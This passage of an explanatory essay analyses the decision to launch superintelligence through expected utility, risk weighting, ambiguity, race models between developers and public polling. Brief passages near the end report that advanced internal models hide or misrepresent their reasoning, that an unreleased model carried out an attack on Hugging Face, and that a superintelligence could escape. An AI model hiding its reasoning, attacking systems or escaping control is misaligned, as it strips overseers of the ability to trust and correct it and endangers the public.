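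But expected utility theory supports the thresholds less than it seems to. The theory's continuity axiom implies that there is some risk of catastrophe at which a person is indifferent between launching and not launching, and that risk is the threshold p*. On the usual modern reading, utilities only describe preferences, so we infer a person's utilities from their threshold, not the threshold from their utilities. Someone who would accept a risk of at most 1% has a utility scale on which the status quo lies 99% of the way from catastrophe to success, and this is rational by the theory's standards.

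The theorem therefore justifies averaging utilities, but not averaging years of life. To get a threshold of 97%, Bostrom also has to assume that 1,400 years of life have 35 times the utility of 40, which a rational person can reject.

### Double or nothing

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whether a strict utilitarian should be neutral about risks to the welfare of the whole world. Bankman-Fried replied, "Yes, that I feel very strongly about" (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, 2022). Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

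Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02. After ten rounds the expected value has risen by a factor of 1.22, but the chance that anyone is still alive is 0.51¹⁰, or about 1 in 840. All the expected value comes from that outcome, in which there are 1,024 Earths. Bankman-Fried's only reservation was that people might have settled the second Earth anyway. When Cowen suggested that the game would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

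Someone can accept the four conditions and still refuse to play. Bankman-Fried also assumed that two Earths are exactly twice as good as one, and the case for the game depends heavily on that assumption. If each extra Earth adds even slightly less value than the last, with a gamma of 0.03, a player should refuse the first round.

Someone who accepts the assumption has no best plan for the game, because whatever number of rounds they plan to play, one more would raise the expected value. But a player who never stops will lose everything with probability 1, which is worse than never starting.

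A launch resembles only the first round, in which the prize is worth twice the status quo and the threshold is 50%. Taking a 49% risk on those terms may be unwise, but it doesn't commit anyone to a second round. The difficulty would return if the survivors of each launch faced another similar gamble, such as building a more powerful and equally dangerous successor.

### The St Petersburg game and the Kelly rule

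Cowen was alluding to the St Petersburg paradox, which Nicolas Bernoulli described in a 1713 letter. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the expected winnings (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), and there is no limit to the number of tosses, so the expected winnings are infinite. But the player has a three in four chance of winning $4 or less, and hardly anyone would pay much to play.

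One answer is that no bank could pay the largest prizes. If the bank had only 2⁴⁰ dollars, about $1.1 trillion, the game would be worth $41. Another is that extra money is worth less to the rich. With log utility and no other wealth, a player should pay at most $4. The paradox returns, however, if the prizes double in utility instead of dollars. An upper limit on utility prevents this and would also give Cowen's player a reason to stop.

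Professional gamblers have a different reason to refuse double or nothing. The Kelly rule is to stake the share of one's money that makes it grow fastest over a long series of bets. At even odds and a 51% chance of winning, that share is 51% minus 49%, or 2%. In a long enough series, a gambler who always stakes 2% will almost certainly finish ahead of one who always stakes some other share, and a gambler who stakes everything each time will almost certainly be ruined.

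That argument is about what nearly always happens over many bets, so it doesn't apply to a bet made once. It also requires that gamblers can choose how much to stake, and nobody can launch superintelligence with only 2% of humanity at risk.

Someone could still apply the rule to a single bet by assuming log utility of whatever is at stake. Losing everything is then infinitely bad, so no prize could justify even a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction. But a world without superintelligence also carries some risk of extinction, so both choices would be infinitely bad and the rule could not rank them. Jones also uses log utility but finds a one-in-three risk of extinction acceptable, because he applies it to the incomes of the living and gives death a finite value.

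### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

Some philosophers think a rational person may care about risk itself, as well as how good each outcome is. The leading theory of this kind is risk-weighted expected utility. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017) explains it with a choice between two jobs. One is dull but stable and has a utility of 4. The other, at a start-up, has a 20% chance of a utility of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7.

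Buchak starts with the value of the worst result, since the person is certain to do at least that well, and adds each possible improvement multiplied by the chance of getting it. The start-up's ordinary expected utility is 1 + (0.8 × 3) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.01 × 1), or 4.01, which just beats the stable job. A cautious person may give the uncertain improvements less weight than their probabilities. If they square each chance, the start-up is worth only 1 + (0.64 × 3) + (0.09 × 2) + (0.0001 × 1), or 3.10, and they should take the stable job.

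For a launch, with catastrophe valued at 0, squaring the chance of success gives a value of (1 − p)²S. Setting this equal to the status quo, Q, gives the threshold:

**p\* = 1 − √(Q/S)**

The table applies this to thresholds from earlier sections. The right-hand column is a new calculation.

| Case | Ordinary threshold | Threshold with chances squared |
|---|---|---|
| Success worth 35 times the status quo | 97% | 83% |
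| Success 150, stagnant status quo 80 | 47% | 27% |
| Success 150, healthy status quo 100 | 33% | 18% |
| Jones, gamma of 2, faster growth and half the mortality | 29% | 16% |
| Jones, gamma of 2, faster growth only | 4.9% | 2.5% |

Risk weighting roughly halves the lower thresholds for acceptable risk, which is enough to change the decision for many people who put the risk between 5 and 20%. It makes less difference when the prize is very large. Someone who believes that success is worth 35 times the status quo should demand a 17% chance of success instead of 3%, but would still accept an 83% risk of failure, which most people would consider insane. To lower the maximum acceptable risk to 10%, they would have to raise chances to about the 34th power. Such a person would trade a 90% chance of 100 years of life for a certainty of three. Risk aversion therefore doesn't plausibly explain why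 someone who accepts the estimate of 35 would refuse a 10% risk. They probably care about something that the estimate leaves out.

The theory's main drawback is inconsistency over time. Suppose a government thinks there is an 11% chance that researchers will ever finish a superintelligence, and that launching it would carry a one-in-eleven risk of catastrophe. If they never finish, the status quo of 100 continues. Today, a plan to launch has a 10% chance of 150, an 89% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of 0. With the chances squared, the plan is worth 98.5, which is less than the status quo, so the government should ban any launch. But if the researchers succeed, launching is worth (10/11)² × 150, or 124, and the government should break its own ban. Under ordinary expected utility, it should favour launching at both times.

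The government's preferences violate independence, because the 89% chance that nothing happens is the same with or without the ban and should not affect the choice. Many sensible people make the same pair of choices in a similar set of gambles that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof that anyone who departs from expected utility must either be inconsistent over time or consider something besides consequences. Buchak denies that this makes them irrational. She may be right about individuals, but inconsistency over time is a serious problem for a treaty on AI, which has to hold when the system is ready.

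### When extinction is not the worst outcome

Risk weighting favours caution in these examples because extinction is the worst outcome and only a launch can cause it. The philosopher Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, shows how much changes if another outcome is worse than extinction.

He first defends risk aversion with the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from each new species she sees. She can visit one reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or another where she has an equal chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher average, but it seems reasonable to choose the first.

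Pettigrew then compares a charity that works to prevent extinction with one that works to end humanity painlessly. In his model, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a billion years of extraordinary happiness and a 1 in 10 million chance of a billion years of equally intense misery. On average, the happy future outweighs the miserable one by 100 to 1, so preventing extinction is a much better cause.

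Suppose a donor raises chances to a power slightly above 1.5, which Pettigrew considers only moderate risk aversion. The weight of the happy future falls to about one in 32 million, while the weight of the miserable one rises to about one in 6.7 million. The miserable future then has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, so the donor should support the charity that hastens extinction. Pettigrew does not say whether people should accept this conclusion or take it as a reason to reject the theory of value behind it.

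*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply in the philosophy journal *The Monist*, argues that strong risk aversion, even if justified, doesn't imply that we should hasten extinction. It suggests that reducing the dangers humanity will face may be better than avoiding them by dying out. This is a good objection to hastening extinction, but it doesn't change how risk aversion affects the AI bet.

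Suppose a launch has an 85% chance of success, worth 150, and a 15% chance of extinction, worth 0. With chances squared, it is worth 108, which is more than a status quo worth 100. If five of those fifteen percentage points are instead the chance of a lasting tyranny worth minus 150, the value drops to 94 and a cautious person should refuse, even though the ordinary expected value is 120, still above the status quo. If such a tyranny were more likely in a stagnant world than after a launch, risk weighting would favour the launch.

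People who agree about every value and probability can still disagree about the bet, and someone may have to choose for all of them. Pettigrew imagines eight climbers roped together, whose leader must decide without consulting them whether to attempt a dangerous section. All eight agree on how good reaching the summit would be and how bad an injury would be, but three are more averse to risk and would turn back. He thinks the leader should turn back, because someone making a choice that may seriously harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them.

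The same division could arise over a launch with a 25% risk and a prize worth 1.5 times the status quo. Risk-neutral people should accept it, while those who square the chance of success should refuse. Buchak holds that when we do not know a person's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as if they had the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Pettigrew thinks this is too strict, because a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people would not take the risk.

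### When nobody knows the probability

The calculations so far treat the risk of a launch as a known number, although published estimates range from below 0.01% to 99.9%. Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people treat unknown chances differently from known ones. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first suggests that they think black is less likely than red and the second suggests that they think it is more likely.

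One rule for such cases is to judge each option by the plausible estimate that makes it look worst. If plausible estimates of the risk run from 5% to 20%, a launch with a prize of 150 is worth at least 120, which beats a certain 100. If they run from 5% to 50%, the launch may be worth only 75, and people should refuse even if most of the estimates are close to 5%. Research that ruled out the highest estimates would then matter much more than research that refined the middle ones.

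A less pessimistic rule gives some weight to the most favorable estimate and the rest to the least favorable. If those estimates are 15% and 60%, launching is justified only if the favorable one gets a weight of at least 59%. The philosopher Isaac Levi would permit any option that comes out ahead on at least one plausible estimate. If the estimates ranged from 5% to 50%, he would permit both launching and refusing, which reflects the evidence but is little help in deciding.

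Judging by the worst estimate does not always favour caution, because the risks of not launching are unknown too. If a stagnant world might have a 60% chance of dying out, the worst estimate for the status quo is 40, and a launch worth at least 75 is better. The rule is useful for someone who trusts a range of estimates but no single number within it, but it can't resolve a dispute about which estimates are plausible enough to include. Including a 99.9% risk, for example, would rule out every launch whose prize was worth less than 1,000 times the status quo.

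### Everyone at once, or some for certain

Jones's models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people, because each person has a 10% chance of dying in both cases. Slides from November (Jones 2025) apply this to deaths from cancer and from AI: "Just total risk that matters". In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones acknowledges that treating the two kinds of death differently could lower the thresholds.

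Parents might prefer a 10% risk of extinction to an independent 10% risk of death for each person. Under independent risks, a parent has a 9% chance of surviving while their child dies, which cannot happen if everyone lives or dies together. Jones's equation leaves out the harm of bereavement, so dying together is not always worse than dying separately.

The much larger difference, as a commenter pointed out to Bostrom, is that survivors can have children. If 10% of people died and population then grew by 1% a year, it would recover in about 11 years. In the earlier example, people alive today account for 100 points of value and later generations for 900. The certain death of 10% would lose about 10 points, while a 10% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100. Anyone who gives future generations even modest weight should reject Jones's equation.

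Risk aversion can also make a 10% risk of extinction worse than the certain death of 10% of people, but only if people apply it to humanity as a whole. Suppose they do this by squaring probabilities. The certain death of 10% leaves 90% of today's value, while a 90% chance of keeping everything is worth only 81%, which makes the risk of extinction as bad as the certain death of 19% of people. If they instead square each individual's 90% chance of survival and add up the results, both cases come to 81%.

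The table of risk-weighted thresholds applies the squaring to humanity as a whole. Ordinary deaths are mostly independent of one another, so their total in a population of billions is nearly certain and risk weighting hardly affects it. The risk of extinction gets the full penalty, so the threshold for AI that halves mortality falls from 29% to 16%. Someone who considers only their own chance of dying has no reason to make that adjustment.

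### Tiny chances of enormous prizes

Each of these theories has unwelcome consequences, and Beckstead and Thomas (2023) prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that no theory can avoid all of them. They imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and barely lowers the chance of getting it. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

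Someone who accepts every trade is *reckless*, meaning that they would give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough prize. Someone who stops is *timid*, meaning that at some point they refuse a tiny extra risk no matter how much it improves the prize. The only other option is to reject transitivity and say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

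If value has no upper limit, maximizing expected value is reckless, even with risk weighting. Squaring a tiny chance makes it far smaller, but a large enough prize still makes up for it. An upper limit on value leads to timidity, which also has strange results. If happy lives in distant galaxies already bring the universe close to the limit, helping hundreds of millions of people on Earth adds almost no value.

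Another proposal is to ignore very small probabilities, but what we ignore would then depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. For example, a 50% chance of ten happy years is also a vast number of slightly different ten-year lives, each with a tiny probability. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by discounting only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, though they show that this version is still timid.

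The AI bet mostly avoids this problem because its probabilities are not tiny. Someone can accept a launch with an 80% chance of success and still refuse every long shot, so they need not be reckless. Refusing it is not timid either, because a 20% chance of failure is a large extra risk and the prize in Bostrom's model is 35 times the status quo rather than unlimited. The devil's terms are far more generous, since after 223 trades his customer would still have an 80% chance of getting 10²²³ years.

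The problem comes back when the prize can grow without limit. If every extra year of life counts fully, a launch with one chance in a billion of success would be worthwhile if the survivors could expect more than 40 billion years each. Counting all the people who might one day live in other galaxies can justify equally slim chances. Anyone who expects a launch to fail but favours it because the prize is so vast is reasoning like the devil's customer.

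## Who would place the bet, who would gain, and what the public accepts

Most of the models so far assume a single decision-maker acting for everyone. But several companies and governments are competing to develop AI, and each would gain more from its own success than from a rival's. Competition may lead them to take a risk that they would all refuse if they could decide together.

### A race between two developers

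Suppose two developers can each race to build superintelligence or wait. If neither races, each keeps a status quo worth 10. If either races, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe worth 0 to both. Otherwise, the winner gets 30 and the loser 5.

If only one developer races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 50%, so racing is worth half of 30, or 15, to that developer, and waiting is worth half of 5, or 2.5, to the other. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so success is worth the average of 30 and 5, or 17.5, to each. The risk of catastrophe halves that to 8.75.

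| Value to one developer | The other waits | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 2.5 |
| Race | 15 | 8.75 |

Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. But if both race, each gets 8.75 instead of the 10 they would get if both waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even if neither developer is reckless or misjudges the risk.

If the two decided together, they would race only at a risk below 43% (1 − 10/17.5). A developer who could race alone would do so at any risk up to 67% (1 − 10/30). Above 67%, neither wants to race alone, so both will wait if each trusts the other to wait. But a developer who expects the other to race should still join in, because waiting would give up the prize without making anyone safer.

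Everyone else bears the risk without choosing it. If success is worth 15 to an ordinary person, whose status quo is also worth 10, the bet is worth taking for them only if the risk is below 33%. At a 50% risk, each developer has reason to join the race, but ordinary people lose from it.

A penalty above 6.25 for racing would stop this race by making waiting the better choice in every case. Sharing the prize equally would also stop it, because racing alone would then be worth 8.75, less than the 10 from waiting.

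### What makes a race more dangerous

The risk in this game is fixed, but real developers can increase it by taking less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

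A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. In the two-developer game, where the loser gets a sixth of the winner's prize, e is about 0.83.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows how capable any of them is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

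**s = μ / (en)**

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

The next table uses the model's formulas with μ set to 1, which means that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the lowest capability to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
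|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model, more teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. So does more information about the teams' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close does the same to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. The model's percentages are not forecasts, since nobody has measured μ or e for real AI companies. The model also leaves out the option of not building the AI.

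### When the most optimistic developer decides

Developers who cared only about the common good could still launch too early. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the action's value, with some error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The action is therefore taken whenever the highest estimate is positive, and that estimate is usually too high.

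In their example, the action's true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. One person alone would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that somebody does is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

The same calculation applies to a launch. Suppose the true risk is 40%, and five developers would each launch if they thought it was below 33%. If their estimates have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, each has a 24% chance of underestimating the risk enough to launch. If their errors are also independent, the chance that at least one launches is 75%. In practice developers read much of the same research, which makes a lone mistake less likely but a shared one more likely.

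One remedy is for each member to demand a higher estimate before acting alone. Another is a majority vote, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those who can act is biased in favour of acting, because people who thought the action was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to take it. This is a serious problem for AI, because someone who thinks superintelligence is too dangerous is unlikely to start a company to build it.

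The curse also works in reverse when any single member can block an action. If every government had to approve a launch, the most pessimistic one would decide, and even a safe launch might never happen. Häggström's demand for the consent of a solid majority, not of everyone, avoids this.

Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the following February. AI companies have far more money at stake, so a similar agreement would probably be harder to keep.

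Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support their principle, because much progress began with people who defied their contemporaries. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the war in Vietnam. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, emphasizes this admission. But humanity survived all its past mistakes, so we can learn little from history about an action that could kill everyone. The rabbits Thomas Austin released in Australia in 1859 destroyed large areas of farmland, but people survived and could respond to the damage.

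### The case for a careful company at the front

Some developers who warn about AI build it anyway. The usual defence is that somebody will build it, so it is better for a careful company to lead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that somebody will. He calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He says that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.

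Amodei does see a way to slow down slightly. Democracies could deny authoritarian countries advanced chips and the equipment to make them, then use the few years' lead this gives them to build AI more carefully. Laws and industry standards would limit the race among their own companies. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommends the essay more for such remedies than for its warnings.

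The race model supports this plan. When all competitors know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% risk of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity lowers the risk to 40%. But Amodei writes that American policymakers have largely rejected even these measures.

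His premise is less helpful to a single company that joins the race. If its rivals are nearly as fast, its lead is small and leaves little time for precautions. Its entry may also make them hurry. Suppose two careless developers would each run a 50% risk, and a third would run only 20%. If each is equally likely to win, the third lowers the average risk to 40%. But if its entry pushes the others' risk up to 65%, the average returns to 50%, and the careful company has not reduced the risk. The defence of joining therefore depends on how rivals respond and on whether the company stays careful.

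On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the center contrasts Anthropic's safety branding with what it calls a reckless attempt to consolidate power.

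More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include Nate Soares, who wants a ban on superintelligence. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) also names Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who belongs to a movement that wants faster technological progress. People with such different views can agree that Anthropic misrepresents itself but would not agree on what it should do instead. The statement doesn't address Amodei's claim that others would soon take Anthropic's place.

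Its best argument is about incentives. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion from its share sale, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and investors who pay that much expect it to compete. Other companies are under pressure too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a report which found that companies now pursue military work they once broadly prohibited. Mistral, a developer the report criticised, objected that it is also dangerous for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone.

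### What insiders fear

Some of the criticism comes from inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said both companies care more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, Fortune (2026) reported.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates spoke to Axios in November. In tests, the companies have found these models difficult or impossible to control, and sources said the most advanced ones sometimes hide or misrepresent their reasoning. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want to stop training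 new models. Employees also fear that executives will put profit before safety.

These accounts are anonymous and don't show what share of employees agree. But the companies did not dismiss the concerns. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

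One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products based on them. This would make misuse by outsiders harder, but Anthropic told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An unreleased model carried out the attack on Hugging Face. If a company used a superintelligence only internally, everyone would still bear the risk that it would escape, and the company could launch it without the public knowing.

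The companies' leaders have also become more open to limits. Sam Altman praised a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits. In September, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic quoted an essay by Amodei to warn that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". This is what we would expect from the two-developer game, in which each side does better if both wait than if both race. But each would do better still by racing while the other waited, so a binding agreement would probably achieve more than asking either company to wait voluntarily.

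### Why the old, the ill and the poor have more to gain

Members of the public also have different interests. In Bostrom's model, the average person has 40 years left, but someone with only 10 is much less likely to survive a long wait. The table applies his formula to people with different life expectancies, assuming that research lowers the risk by 10% a year. All figures outside the 40-year row are new calculations.

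| Years left without superintelligence | Highest risk at which to launch at once | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | none |
| 10 | 48% | 4 months |
| 20 | 32% | 4.3 years |
| 40 | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 13% | 12.7 years |

If everyone waited the 9.4 years that are best for the average person, someone expected to live 10 more years would have a 61% chance of dying before the launch, and someone expected to live 60 more years would have a 14% chance. The real difference is probably larger, because the formula gives each person a constant yearly risk of death, whereas most young people face very little risk for decades.

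The best wait before launch is also shorter for people who are poor or ill, because a successful launch would improve their lives most. In the earlier example with a 3% discount rate, the best wait fell from about 11 years to four when a successful launch made life ten times as good.

But the poor gain only if the benefits reach them. Bostrom notes that citizens of leading countries may benefit more than others, and that the people who carry out a successful launch may get a disproportionate share of the profits and glory, but he leaves both out of his models. If treatments for ageing took ten years to reach a poor country, only 37% of people there with a remaining life expectancy of 10 years would live to receive them. Someone who expects that delay has less reason to favour an early launch than the table implies.

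A fair vote wouldn't remove the conflict. Half the world's people are younger than about 30, so a vote based only on self-interest would probably favour a fairly long wait, during which many of the oldest and sickest would die.

### What the polls show

Opinion polls suggest that most Americans want AI companies to be more cautious. In April and May 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank, surveyed 3,128 American adults. They asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or put speed first even if that means fewer rules. Eighty percent chose maintaining the rules, and 9% chose speed.

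That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. 64% thought either that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The 64% includes both people who would eventually accept superhuman AI and people who never would, so it doesn't show how many oppose developing it at all.

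These answers fit Häggström's view that the public has not agreed to the bet. They also conflict with the short waits that are optimal in Bostrom's models, since someone who demands proof of safety would not launch at a risk of 19%. But they don't confirm Häggström's guess that most people would refuse even a 1% risk in return for a much longer life, because neither question gave a probability of extinction or mentioned a cure for ageing.

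Bostrom could reply that people's stated views may not match their interests. In a footnote, he gives several reasons, including different beliefs about how dangerous AI is and how good life would be afterwards. This is a fair caution about polls, but it doesn't show that better-informed people would accept his trade-off. Both surveys also covered only Americans, and if Jones is right, people in poorer countries may be more willing to take the risk.

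A better test would describe the possible benefits, state a risk of extinction and offer a choice between launching now, waiting ten years for a lower risk, and never launching. Asking the same people about several levels of risk would show at what level they stop accepting the bet. Comparing the answers by age, health and income would show whether those with the most to gain from an early launch want one.
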